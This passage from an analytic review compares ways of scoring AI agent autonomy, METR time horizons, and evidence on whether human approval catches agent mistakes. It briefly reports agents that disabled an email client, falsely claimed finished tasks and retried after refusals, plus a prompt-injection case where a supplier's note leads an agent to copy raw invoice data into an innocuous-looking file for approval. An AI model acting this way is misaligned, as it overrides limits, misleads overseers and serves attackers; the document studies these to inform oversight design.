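More autonomy was associated with lower costs upstream, near the factory, and higher costs downstream, near the customer. Only the results for the distributor and the retailer are significant at the usual 0.05 level, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing four firms. A combined model supports the pattern somewhat better, with a p-value of 0.015 for the trend along the chain.

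Trumpler and colleagues suggest that upstream firms face more uncertainty, so independent planning helps them, while downstream firms may benefit from tighter human oversight. The experiment can't show whether tighter oversight helps downstream firms, because its "user" was a simple function that approved every request. Consulting it never stopped a bad order or supplied any information. A real manager might have helped the retailer or made things worse.

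The agents also played badly. Each aimed for a service level of at least 95%, but the average share of orders filled ranged from 82% at the factory to 29% at the retailer. Better agents might produce a different pattern. The paper concludes that autonomy is independent of capability, but its experiment varied the instructions rather than the model's capability. It therefore shows only that performance didn't rise consistently with autonomy.

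### Time horizons measure capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a widely cited "time horizon" for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model would complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert would take. The time horizon doesn't measure autonomy, although it sounds as if it does.

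To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses expert estimates where it lacks reliable times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR says this isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously. An agent typically finishes a task several times faster than a person, and the horizon doesn't measure whether anyone would supervise the agent in real use.

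In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by October 2026, and horizons were doubling roughly every 129 days. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, had no published horizon. Since May, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

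METR released an update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

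The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. When METR (2026) expanded its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) later corrected an error in its model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

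Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released, that horizons on real work may be much shorter. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of only a few hours, but the figure isn't directly comparable with METR's because OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over.

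METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with the 99.9th percentile turn in its own data, which lasted about 42 minutes, and concludes that people give agents less latitude than they can handle. It notes in a footnote, however, that it doesn't attempt to reason across the two metrics. That caution is justified, because METR's figure is the time a person would need. If an agent works five times as fast, it finishes a five-hour task in an hour, which removes most of the gap. And an agent that fails half the time can't really "handle" the task unsupervised.

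### What each method can see

| Method | What it can see | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | What the settings and tools permit | A rater's time, with no runs | Anyone who has the code |
| Usage data (Anthropic) | Approvals, interruptions and actions in real use | Logging, classification and privacy protection | The model's provider, or a company that logs its own agents |
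| Task-log score (Trumpler and colleagues) | How many tasks the agent generates and how many need consultation | Adding a task log to the agent | The agent's developer or operator |
| Time horizon (METR) | How long a task the model can complete | About 1,000 runs over one to two weeks per model, plus paid experts | Anyone with the model and suitable tasks, though some of METR's are private |

Claude Code gives a rough idea of how much an agent's behaviour can differ from what its code suggests. A rater who looked only at its default setting would give it the lowest autonomy score for "human in the loop". That score would be wrong for about a fifth of new users' sessions and more than two-fifths of the most experienced users' sessions, because the agent ran without any manual approval in those sessions.

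Run-time data are limited to what has happened so far. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment in one run in a thousand, someone who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Static analysis of the code might find the path to that payment before the first run.

Researchers could test how well code scores predict behaviour by scoring a set of agents from their code and launch settings, running them all on the same tasks, and counting how often each consults a person. Real people would need to answer the agents' questions, because a test with a simulated user who always says yes could count the consultations but not show whether they prevented any mistakes.

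## Do different scales give the same agent the same score?

When a user switches a coding agent from asking for approval of every command to running all commands automatically, its autonomy score rises by one or more levels on some scales and stays the same on others.

### Four rival scales

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE levels for cars to AI agents in general and also grade three other properties. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the SAE levels but writes about machines that work in a team with people and may sometimes need to refuse an order.

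| Level | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | (none) | Acts only as its principal (the person in charge) dictates | Follows a fixed program |
| **1** | Operator: the user plans, and the agent helps on demand | Does one automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | Supports actions that a person performs |
| **2** | Collaborator: both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control | Acts alone on well-defined subtasks |
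| **3** | Consultant: the agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control |
| **4** | Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Acts alone continuously, but a person can override it |
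| **5** | Observer: the user can watch or switch the agent off | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Acts alone in all conditions |

Feng and colleagues also list the controls an agent needs at each level. At level 1, the user must invoke the agent or approve its actions. At level 2, the user and the agent must be able to hand control to each other. A level 3 agent needs a way to collect detailed feedback, and a level 4 agent must seek approval for consequential actions. At level 5, the only control is an emergency off-switch. As of June 2025, Microsoft Copilot was at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Gemini Deep Research at level 3, and the agents Devin and Manus at level 4.

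Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade three other properties from 0 to 5. Efficacy is an agent's power to change its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries ("mediated"), or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity rises from a single, direct goal to goals that the agent sets for itself. Generality rises from one task to the full range of human cognitive tasks. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both have autonomy level 3. But AlphaGo scores only 1 for both efficacy and generality, because it plays a single game in a simulated environment, while Claude scores 3 on both.

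On Mirsky's scale, the step from level 2 to level 3 depends on the agent's judgement. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a mapped room but needs human help with new obstacles is at level 2. A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls a surgeon when it detects unexpected bleeding is at level 3, because it decides when to hand back control.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) measures how far a system directs itself on seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, persistence over time, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. A level 1 system only reacts to explicit triggers, a level 2 system follows rules or schedules, and a level 3 system adapts to its context. A level 4 system starts actions from its own internal state, and a level 5 system sets and revises its own goals.

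Each dimension gets one score for when the system is in use and another for when it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass the "Idle-Gap Test", in which the tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and the system must still act from its internal state. Claude Code averages 2.29 in use and 0.57 idle. The idle score comes entirely from runs its user has scheduled.

### One coding agent in two settings

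Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent runs on the developer's machine, where it can edit files, browse the web and run any command. It plans the work itself, shows each step on screen, and continues until it judges the task complete. The agent has two settings. In the first, it waits for the developer to approve every command and edit. In the second, it proceeds without approval, but the developer can interrupt to correct it and it can ask questions.

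Nobody seems to have published scores for one agent on all of these scales, so the table applies each scale's criteria to this invented agent. Where possible, it follows published examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and Claude Code for Presgraves. A newer model might deserve higher scores for goal complexity and generality, but those scores would still be the same in both settings.

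| Scale | Every command approved | Full auto-approval | Does the score move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: user's role | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Same: efficacy | 3 | 4 | Probably |
| Same: goal complexity | 4 | 4 | No |
| Same: generality | 3 | 3 | No |
| Mirsky | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Presgraves: in use | 2.29 | 2.29 | No |
| Same: idle | 0.57 or less | 0.57 | Possibly |
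| Händler: autonomy in decomposition, action management and resource use | 2 | 2 | No |
| Händler: alignment in action management | 2 | 2 | No |
| Cihon and colleagues: human in the loop | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Same: actions, environment, orchestration | Higher | Higher | No |
| Same: observability | Lower | Lower | No |

Several of these scores are debatable, especially those for the user's role. Approval before each action is a level 1 control, but at level 1 the user also does the planning, and this agent does its own. With auto-approval, level 4 is only the nearest fit. The agent lacks the approval step that level 4 requires, but it isn't at level 5 either, because the developer can do more than switch it off.

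Feng and colleagues also propose a test that would assign different levels. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts tasks without help and is at level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the user offers approvals and rejections in the next round, where success means level 4, and more help in later rounds. If the coding agent needs approval for every command, it would get stuck in the first round and, if its model is good enough, pass in the second. That would put it at level 4, although the list of controls puts it at level 1. With auto-approval, it would be at level 5. A weaker model with auto-approval might fail the first round and get a lower level, so the test also measures capability, which the definition was supposed to exclude.

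Requiring approval for every command could lower the idle score, because a scheduled run would stop at its first command until someone returned to approve it. The score for the agent in use should not change, because none of Presgraves' tests mentions approval.

### What each scale grades

The scores that clearly change measure the relationship between the agent and a person. Lassiter and Bent describe a simpler, four-level scale of this kind from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The coding agent would move from "low-action autonomy", where the system proceeds only if a human approves, to "medium-action autonomy", where it acts unless a human stops it. This scale fits the switch better than any of the six-level scales, but it doesn't measure what the agent can do.

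Händler's autonomy levels don't change between the two settings because they are based on the architecture, which is the same in both. His alignment level doesn't change either, because the developer can correct the agent during a run in both settings. Goal complexity and generality measure the difficulty and breadth of the tasks the agent can handle, which an approval prompt doesn't affect.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels are harder to interpret because they combine the range of tasks with the amount of oversight. Lassiter and Bent classify this scale as one based on the agent's task performance. The levels describe what a system "can" do, so a rater who takes that to mean ability would give the coding agent a 3 in both settings. The two parts can also conflict. The overnight invoice script does a single automated task, which suggests level 1, but runs without any oversight, which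 suggests level 5.

Efficacy is supposed to grade the power to act, but approval affects it because an environment counts as mediated when the agent's outputs need a human decision or action before they have real-world effects. An agent that waits for approval fits that definition. Without approval, the agent can change the developer's files directly, but files aren't physical objects, so the score of 4 requires a generous reading of "physical". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids the problem by treating approval as part of autonomy and reversibility as part of agency. Deleting a database without a backup, for example, is irreversible even if someone approved it.

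Other papers use "autonomy" for capability alone. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of tasks on which its success rate passes a chosen threshold. By this definition, the approval setting would affect the agent's level only if the person's decisions changed how often the agent succeeded. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one level for what it can do and another for what a company allows it to do, so the switch to auto-approval would change only the second.

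These differences make it risky to translate levels from one scale to another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum level of autonomy for the products it covers, and equates level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with level 2 on the user-role scale. But an agent at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 does most tasks alone and needs input only on critical decisions. That sounds more like level 3 on the user-role scale, where the agent does most of the work and consults its user.

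Two scales gave Manus, a real product, very different scores. It was at level 4 out of 5 on a scale based on the user's role, but Presgraves gives a later version an average of 2.43 out of 5 in use and 0.71 when idle. Both results could be right, because Manus needs little help once it has a task but does almost nothing until it is given one.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a single autonomy framework for scientific AI, with six levels based on human intervention. It also recommends reporting capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk separately. This would prevent some of the confusion above if other researchers adopted the same definition of autonomy.

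### Shell access at level 2

A real case shows how low a powerful agent can score. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used the OpenClaw framework to set up six agents on isolated virtual machines. The agents had email accounts and persistent memory, and they could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

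Shapira and colleagues judge that these agents "appear to operate" at Mirsky's level 2, the same level as a robot vacuum cleaner. The agents could send email, manage files and run commands by themselves, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. For example, one agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email client and didn't properly check whether the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished.

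The same agents would score "higher" on actions under Cihon and colleagues' criteria, because they could run any code. They would probably be around level 4 on the user-role scale when handling email, since they answered routine messages alone and referred edge cases to their owners.

Those referrals also make the level 2 judgement less certain, because level 3 requires an agent to hand difficult cases to a person. Shapira and colleagues base their judgement on reliability, but Mirsky's scale doesn't specify how often an agent must hand over a case when it should. Counting requests for help wouldn't determine the level either, because the agents often asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously, but went ahead in other cases where they should have stopped.

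An agent that learns to stop and ask its user when it can't handle a task can rise from level 2 to level 3 on Mirsky's scale. The same improvement can only lower its level on the user-role scale or leave it unchanged, because the user becomes more involved.

### How well tested are the scales?

Most of these scales rest on arguments and examples. Feng and colleagues didn't run their assisted evaluation, and Mirsky illustrates each level with a machine but doesn't test whether other people would classify those machines the same way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems themselves and call for further work on measurement. Lassiter and Bent point out that the generality levels depend on whether an agent has "mastered" a task, a term the scale never defines.

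The placement of the *Agents of Chaos* agents isn't independent support for Mirsky's scale, because Mirsky co-wrote that paper and the placement is a judgement, not a test result.

The user-role scale has had the widest trial. Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, applied it to the 30 products in their index using public information, without running experiments. Many products didn't fit a single level. ChatGPT Agent covered levels 2 to 4, and HubSpot's Breeze agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing them but at level 5 once automatic triggers started them. A range is more accurate than a single number for these products, but a range that covers three of the five levels doesn't distinguish a product from many others. A second annotator reviewed every entry in the index, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350. Most of those entries had nothing to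 do with autonomy, so the figure doesn't show how well raters agree on levels.

Companies may use these scales before better evidence is available. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the user-role levels to assess the risk of agents that companies build for themselves.

Presgraves provides the most explicit criteria of the four, with a written test for every level of every dimension. But he scored all six systems himself, including Airi, an AI companion he developed, which came first with an average of 3.71 in use and 3.86 idle. Hermes Agent and Manus tied for second in use, at 2.43. He based Airi's scores on about eleven months of direct interaction, and the other systems' scores on documentation and known product behaviour as of May 2026. He discloses all this and calls the other systems' scores provisional.

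Airi's lead when idle also depends on how raters treat the internal timer that wakes the system, which would normally limit it to level 2. Presgraves argues that the timer only provides computing time, while Airi's internal state determines what the system does. He accepts that a rater who rejected this argument would cap the affected scores at 2. If the cap applied to all six of Airi's idle scores of 4, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's 1.86.

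The written tests haven't prevented inconsistent scoring. Presgraves gives Claude Code, Manus and Hermes Agent level 4 for environmental agency in use, citing abilities such as editing files and running code within a task. But the test for level 4 requires a system to monitor its environment and act on it "without task prompts". Scoring Claude Code at level 3 would lower its average from 2.29 to 2.14.

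Code inspection seems to be the only scheme in the comparison table with a published kappa for ratings of actual agents, and that kappa came from ten applications. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), three raters reached higher agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, when they sorted developers' survey answers about AI autonomy into five levels. Survey answers are easier to rate because they are short and every rater can read them in full, whereas raters of an agent may look at different parts of its code, settings and behaviour.

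### What validation would require

A proper test would need raters who had developed neither the scale nor the agents. They would score the same agents separately, from the same evidence, with each agent's version and settings fixed. The sample would also need to include agents at every level, which the code-inspection pilot's sample did not.

Agreement between raters wouldn't be enough, because they can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. Researchers could also change one feature of an agent at a time and check that only the relevant scores change. For example, switching on auto-approval should change a score for the user's role but not one for generality, while switching to a stronger model should change only the generality score. If both changes affect the same score, it measures a mixture of the two properties, as the assisted evaluation would.

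The scores should also predict what agents do. For the user-role scale, researchers could use the same test as for code scores and count how often agents consult real people. For Mirsky's level 3, they could mix ordinary tasks with impossible ones, such as one that needs a password nobody has supplied. An agent that recognises its limits should hand back the impossible tasks and finish the ordinary ones. Both counts matter, because an agent that handed back everything would score perfectly on the impossible tasks.

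The Idle-Gap Test is specific enough to run. A tester could remove a system's prompts, schedules and outside events, leave it alone for a week, and give the logs to raters who don't know which system produced them. Presgraves has no equivalent test for level 4 while a system is in use, so those scores depend on a rater's judgement. His averages also treat ordinal levels as quantities, as a sum of Händler's levels would. He acknowledges this and recommends using the separate scores.

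## Can a score tell how much human oversight an agent needs?

How much human oversight an agent needs depends on its autonomy, what could go wrong, and whether a person could prevent it. An autonomy score only describes how the agent works or how people have set it up, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the agent needs more oversight.

Scores that already count oversight are the weakest basis for inferring how much oversight an agent needs, because they measure how much it has. Cihon and colleagues score an agent higher if it never consults a person, and Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role. Suppose a company gives more oversight to agents with higher scores. Its invoice agent scores "higher" on human in the loop, so the company tells a clerk to approve every payment. The score then drops to "lower". Under the company's rule, the agent now needs little oversight,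 so the clerk can stop approving payments, and the score goes back up.

Händler's autonomy levels mostly avoid this problem, because they depend on who determines the agents' steps. But they don't show how much harm an agent could do, as the overnight invoice script illustrated. In Anthropic's ratings of real tool calls, risk and autonomy didn't rise and fall together.

### Two agents with the same score

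Imagine two agents built with the older version of AutoGen. Each has one tool, runs in a container without a browser, stops after 12 rounds, keeps logs and never consults anyone. One looks up weather forecasts for a company's delivery drivers, and the other pays the company's invoices.

| | Weather agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Middle | Middle |
| **Environment** | Lower | Lower |
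| **Orchestration** | Middle | Middle |
| **Human in the loop** | Higher | Higher |
| **Observability** | Middle | Middle |
| **A typical mistake** | A driver gets the wrong forecast | The wrong supplier gets €2,000 |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | The next forecast corrects it | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates |

The code scores are identical, but few companies would want a clerk to approve every forecast, and many would want one to approve at least the larger payments.

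Sorting tools into those that read data and those that change something, as Stein did, would separate these two agents, but it wouldn't determine how much oversight each needs. If a building site used the weather agent to decide when its cranes could operate, a wrong wind forecast could kill someone, even though neither the agent's code nor its tool would have changed.

### What the score leaves out

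How much oversight an agent needs also depends on at least four facts: how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how reliable the agent is on the task, and whether the overseer can understand a problem and act in time.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists autonomy among five factors that affect how likely an agent is to cause harm, but not among the five that affect how severe the harm would be. The other four likelihood factors are the complexity of the task, the complexity of the system, exposure to outside systems and reliance on another organisation's agent. The severity factors include access to sensitive data and the reversibility of the agent's actions.

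One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can use such facts. Dayos, which sells automation software, built an agent to handle its own IT support requests. The company scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, although the person who made the request confirms the result and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Because the amount of oversight depends on the type of request, a single score for the whole agent couldn't specify it.

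Some of Dayos's classifications are debatable. It treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access doesn't help if they have already copied a confidential file. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates for any type of request.

The overseer can misunderstand what they are approving even when the approval screen is accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

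An agent can also act too fast for a person to intervene. A person watching an agent trade shares can't stop a trade that takes a few milliseconds. In that case, a hard limit on the size of each trade would help more than a supervisor.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Requiring approval may provide little oversight if people soon approve everything out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

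An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

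The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product decision. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have by default run in "auto mode", in which the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

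Switching to auto mode raises an agent's autonomy score on any scale that counts human approvals. But if Anthropic's results hold up in ordinary use, the agent will run fewer dangerous commands. The score reflects that a person has stopped checking commands, but not that the person was missing most of the dangerous ones or that something else now does the checking.

Problems with approval also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script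 to run.

Better approval screens seem to help people judge an agent's requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, using one of four approval screens. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
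| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Even with the best screen, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they did no better than with the log when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

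The volunteers who saw only a short description still caught 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were different, but the volunteers also had more reason to stay alert, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is probably closer to real work.

For oversight to work, rejecting an agent's request also has to prevent the harm. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee said that after they refused several requests, the agent tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

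Approval fatigue is therefore a good argument against asking people to approve every action, but a weaker one against asking them to approve a few important actions and explaining the consequences. The next problem is deciding which actions are important enough to require approval.

### When is approval worth its cost?

A simple calculation of expected loss can help. For each action:

```
cost without approval = p × L
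cost with approval    = c + (1 − d) × p × L + (1 − p) × f × r
```

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, and d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. In the last term, f is the share of correct actions that the reviewer rejects by mistake, and r is the cost of each such rejection.

Suppose the payment agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, and each wrong payment loses €2,000. A reviewer's time costs €40 an hour, and wrongly rejecting a payment costs €4 in extra work. These figures are invented. The catch rates, review times and wrong rejections for the two approval screens below come from Hossain and colleagues' study. The tired reviewer catches 5% of wrong payments, the rate Anthropic found late in a session, and is generously assumed never to reject a correct payment and to take as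 long as someone reading a short description.

| Oversight | Reviewer's time | Missed errors | Wrong rejections | Expected cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0.00 | €10.00 | €0.00 | €10.00 |
| Short description (45% caught) | €0.18 | €5.50 | €0.33 | €6.01 |
| Summary of consequences (76% caught) | €0.37 | €2.42 | €0.56 | €3.35 |
| Tired reviewer (5% caught) | €0.18 | €9.50 | €0.00 | €9.68 |

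Approval is worthwhile in all three cases, but a tired reviewer saves only €0.32 per payment, while an attentive one with a good screen saves €6.65.

The answer is different for the weather agent. If it makes mistakes equally often and each one costs €1, the expected loss is half a cent per forecast. Having someone read a short prompt to prevent that loss would cost 18 cents, which is 36 times as much.

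The same formula can set a threshold for which of an agent's actions need approval. With the short description, approval is worth its cost when a mistake would lose more than about €230. If the agent became ten times as reliable, the threshold would rise to about €2,300. With the tired reviewer and the original error rate, it would be over €700. So a company could let small payments through and ask a person about large ones. The right threshold would depend on error rates, losses and reviewers, none of which the code scores measure.

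Expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million also has an expected cost of €10, but a small company might not survive the loss, so it should probably block such payments altogether. The calculation can also leave out people who have no say in it. If the company counts only its own losses, it will ignore the harm to a supplier who isn't paid.

Some scores count oversight only as a burden. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose an "Agentic Oversight Index" for personal agents:

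```
index = U − λ × P
```

U is the net value of the agent's work, scaled from −1 to 1. P is the burden of oversight on people, and λ is the weight given to that burden. If U stays the same, more oversight lowers the index. For the payment agent, though, a reviewer who prevents wrong payments raises U. The index could help a company notice that it is spending too much time on reviews, but a high index wouldn't show that the agent was safe to leave alone.

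### Proposals for the missing step

Several proposals try to use facts about an agent to decide what oversight it needs. Companies have adopted parts of some of them, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them reduces harm.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by staff at ExxonMobil, sets out a procedure for choosing how much to permit. Its capability scale runs from C1 to C5, and its permission scale from A1 to A5:

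- **A1:** the agent does single, bounded tasks when a person calls it.
- **A2:** it gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3:** it acts under supervision. A person approves its actions, or the company can reverse them or limit the damage.
- **A4:** people set goals and limits but don't supervise the steps.
- **A5:** people set only the policies within which it operates.

An agent's capability level caps its permission level, so a C4 agent can have at most A4 permission. If reviewers find the risk unacceptable, they choose a lower permission level. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the company must redesign the system.

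ExxonMobil applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers interpret reports on oil and gas wells. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can independently verify its answers, and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

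These decisions are sensible, but the hardest part of the procedure is a single question, whether the risk is acceptable, and ExxonMobil answers it with its existing risk questionnaires. Reversibility can also be hard to judge. The paper describes the first system's repairs as reversible, yet warns that they could lower data quality without anyone noticing, and people can't reverse a mistake they haven't noticed. The two cases show that a company can use the procedure, but not that two reviewers would choose the same level. The paper leaves wider evaluation to future work.

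### A formula for risk

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a numerical score for agents at financial institutions:

```
R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T
```

I is the harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the agent's tools, weighted by type: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for reversible changes and 5 for irreversible ones. T can't exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Scores of at least 28.5 put an agent in Tier 1, which gets the strictest testing, and scores below 15.2 put it in Tier 3, which gets the lightest.

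Unlike the code scores, this formula separates the weather agent from the payment agent, even though both have an A of 5. If the weather agent has an impact of 1, it scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is Tier 3. If the payment agent has an impact of 8, it scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26, which is Tier 2. The cap on T also stops harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's invented agents has 60 tools that only read internal data, and it scores just 9.2.

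But the formula counts existing oversight as part of A, so it has the circularity described earlier. If a clerk starts approving every payment, A falls to 1, the payment agent's score falls to 6.8, and the agent moves to Tier 3. An agent whose every action needs approval can never leave Tier 3, because its score can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Even an agent that trades shares would get the lightest testing if a person had to approve every trade, including when that person approves them all without reading them.

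Evaluators could fix this by calculating the score twice, once as if nobody reviewed the agent's actions and once with the planned reviews. The first score would show how much depends on the reviewer. The second should credit reviewers only with the share of mistakes they have been shown to catch.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider system in a simulation with 17 invented agents. They examined how one agent's failure should affect the agents that depend on it, and whether a monitor could detect changes in agents' reasoning. They didn't test whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm. The tiers determine how much testing an agent gets, not which of its actions a person should approve.

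### Certificates and earned autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so adding a payment tool to the weather agent would require a new review.

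A certificate of this kind would show that an agent involves its user at least as much as its developer promised, but not whether that is enough. The assisted evaluation wouldn't show this either, because an agent passes by reaching a chosen success rate, however harmful its failures are. If the required rate were 95%, a payment agent could pass without any help while sending one payment in 20 to the wrong account. Feng and colleagues propose both ideas but haven't tested either. They also leave open how to stop users from approving requests without thinking.

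Another idea is to start with close oversight and relax it as the agent proves reliable. Under ExxonMobil's procedure, a C4 system could begin at A2 and move to A3 as the company gains confidence and gets better at reversing mistakes. Dayos also plans to reconsider some of the tasks its agent is barred from doing.

It is hard to know when an agent has proved reliable. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent actions, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. The payment agent would need to make about 600 correct payments in a row to show that its error rate is below 1 in 200, and about 6,000 to show that it is below 1 in 2,000. A new model could change the agent's behaviour, so the count should probably restart when the company switches models.

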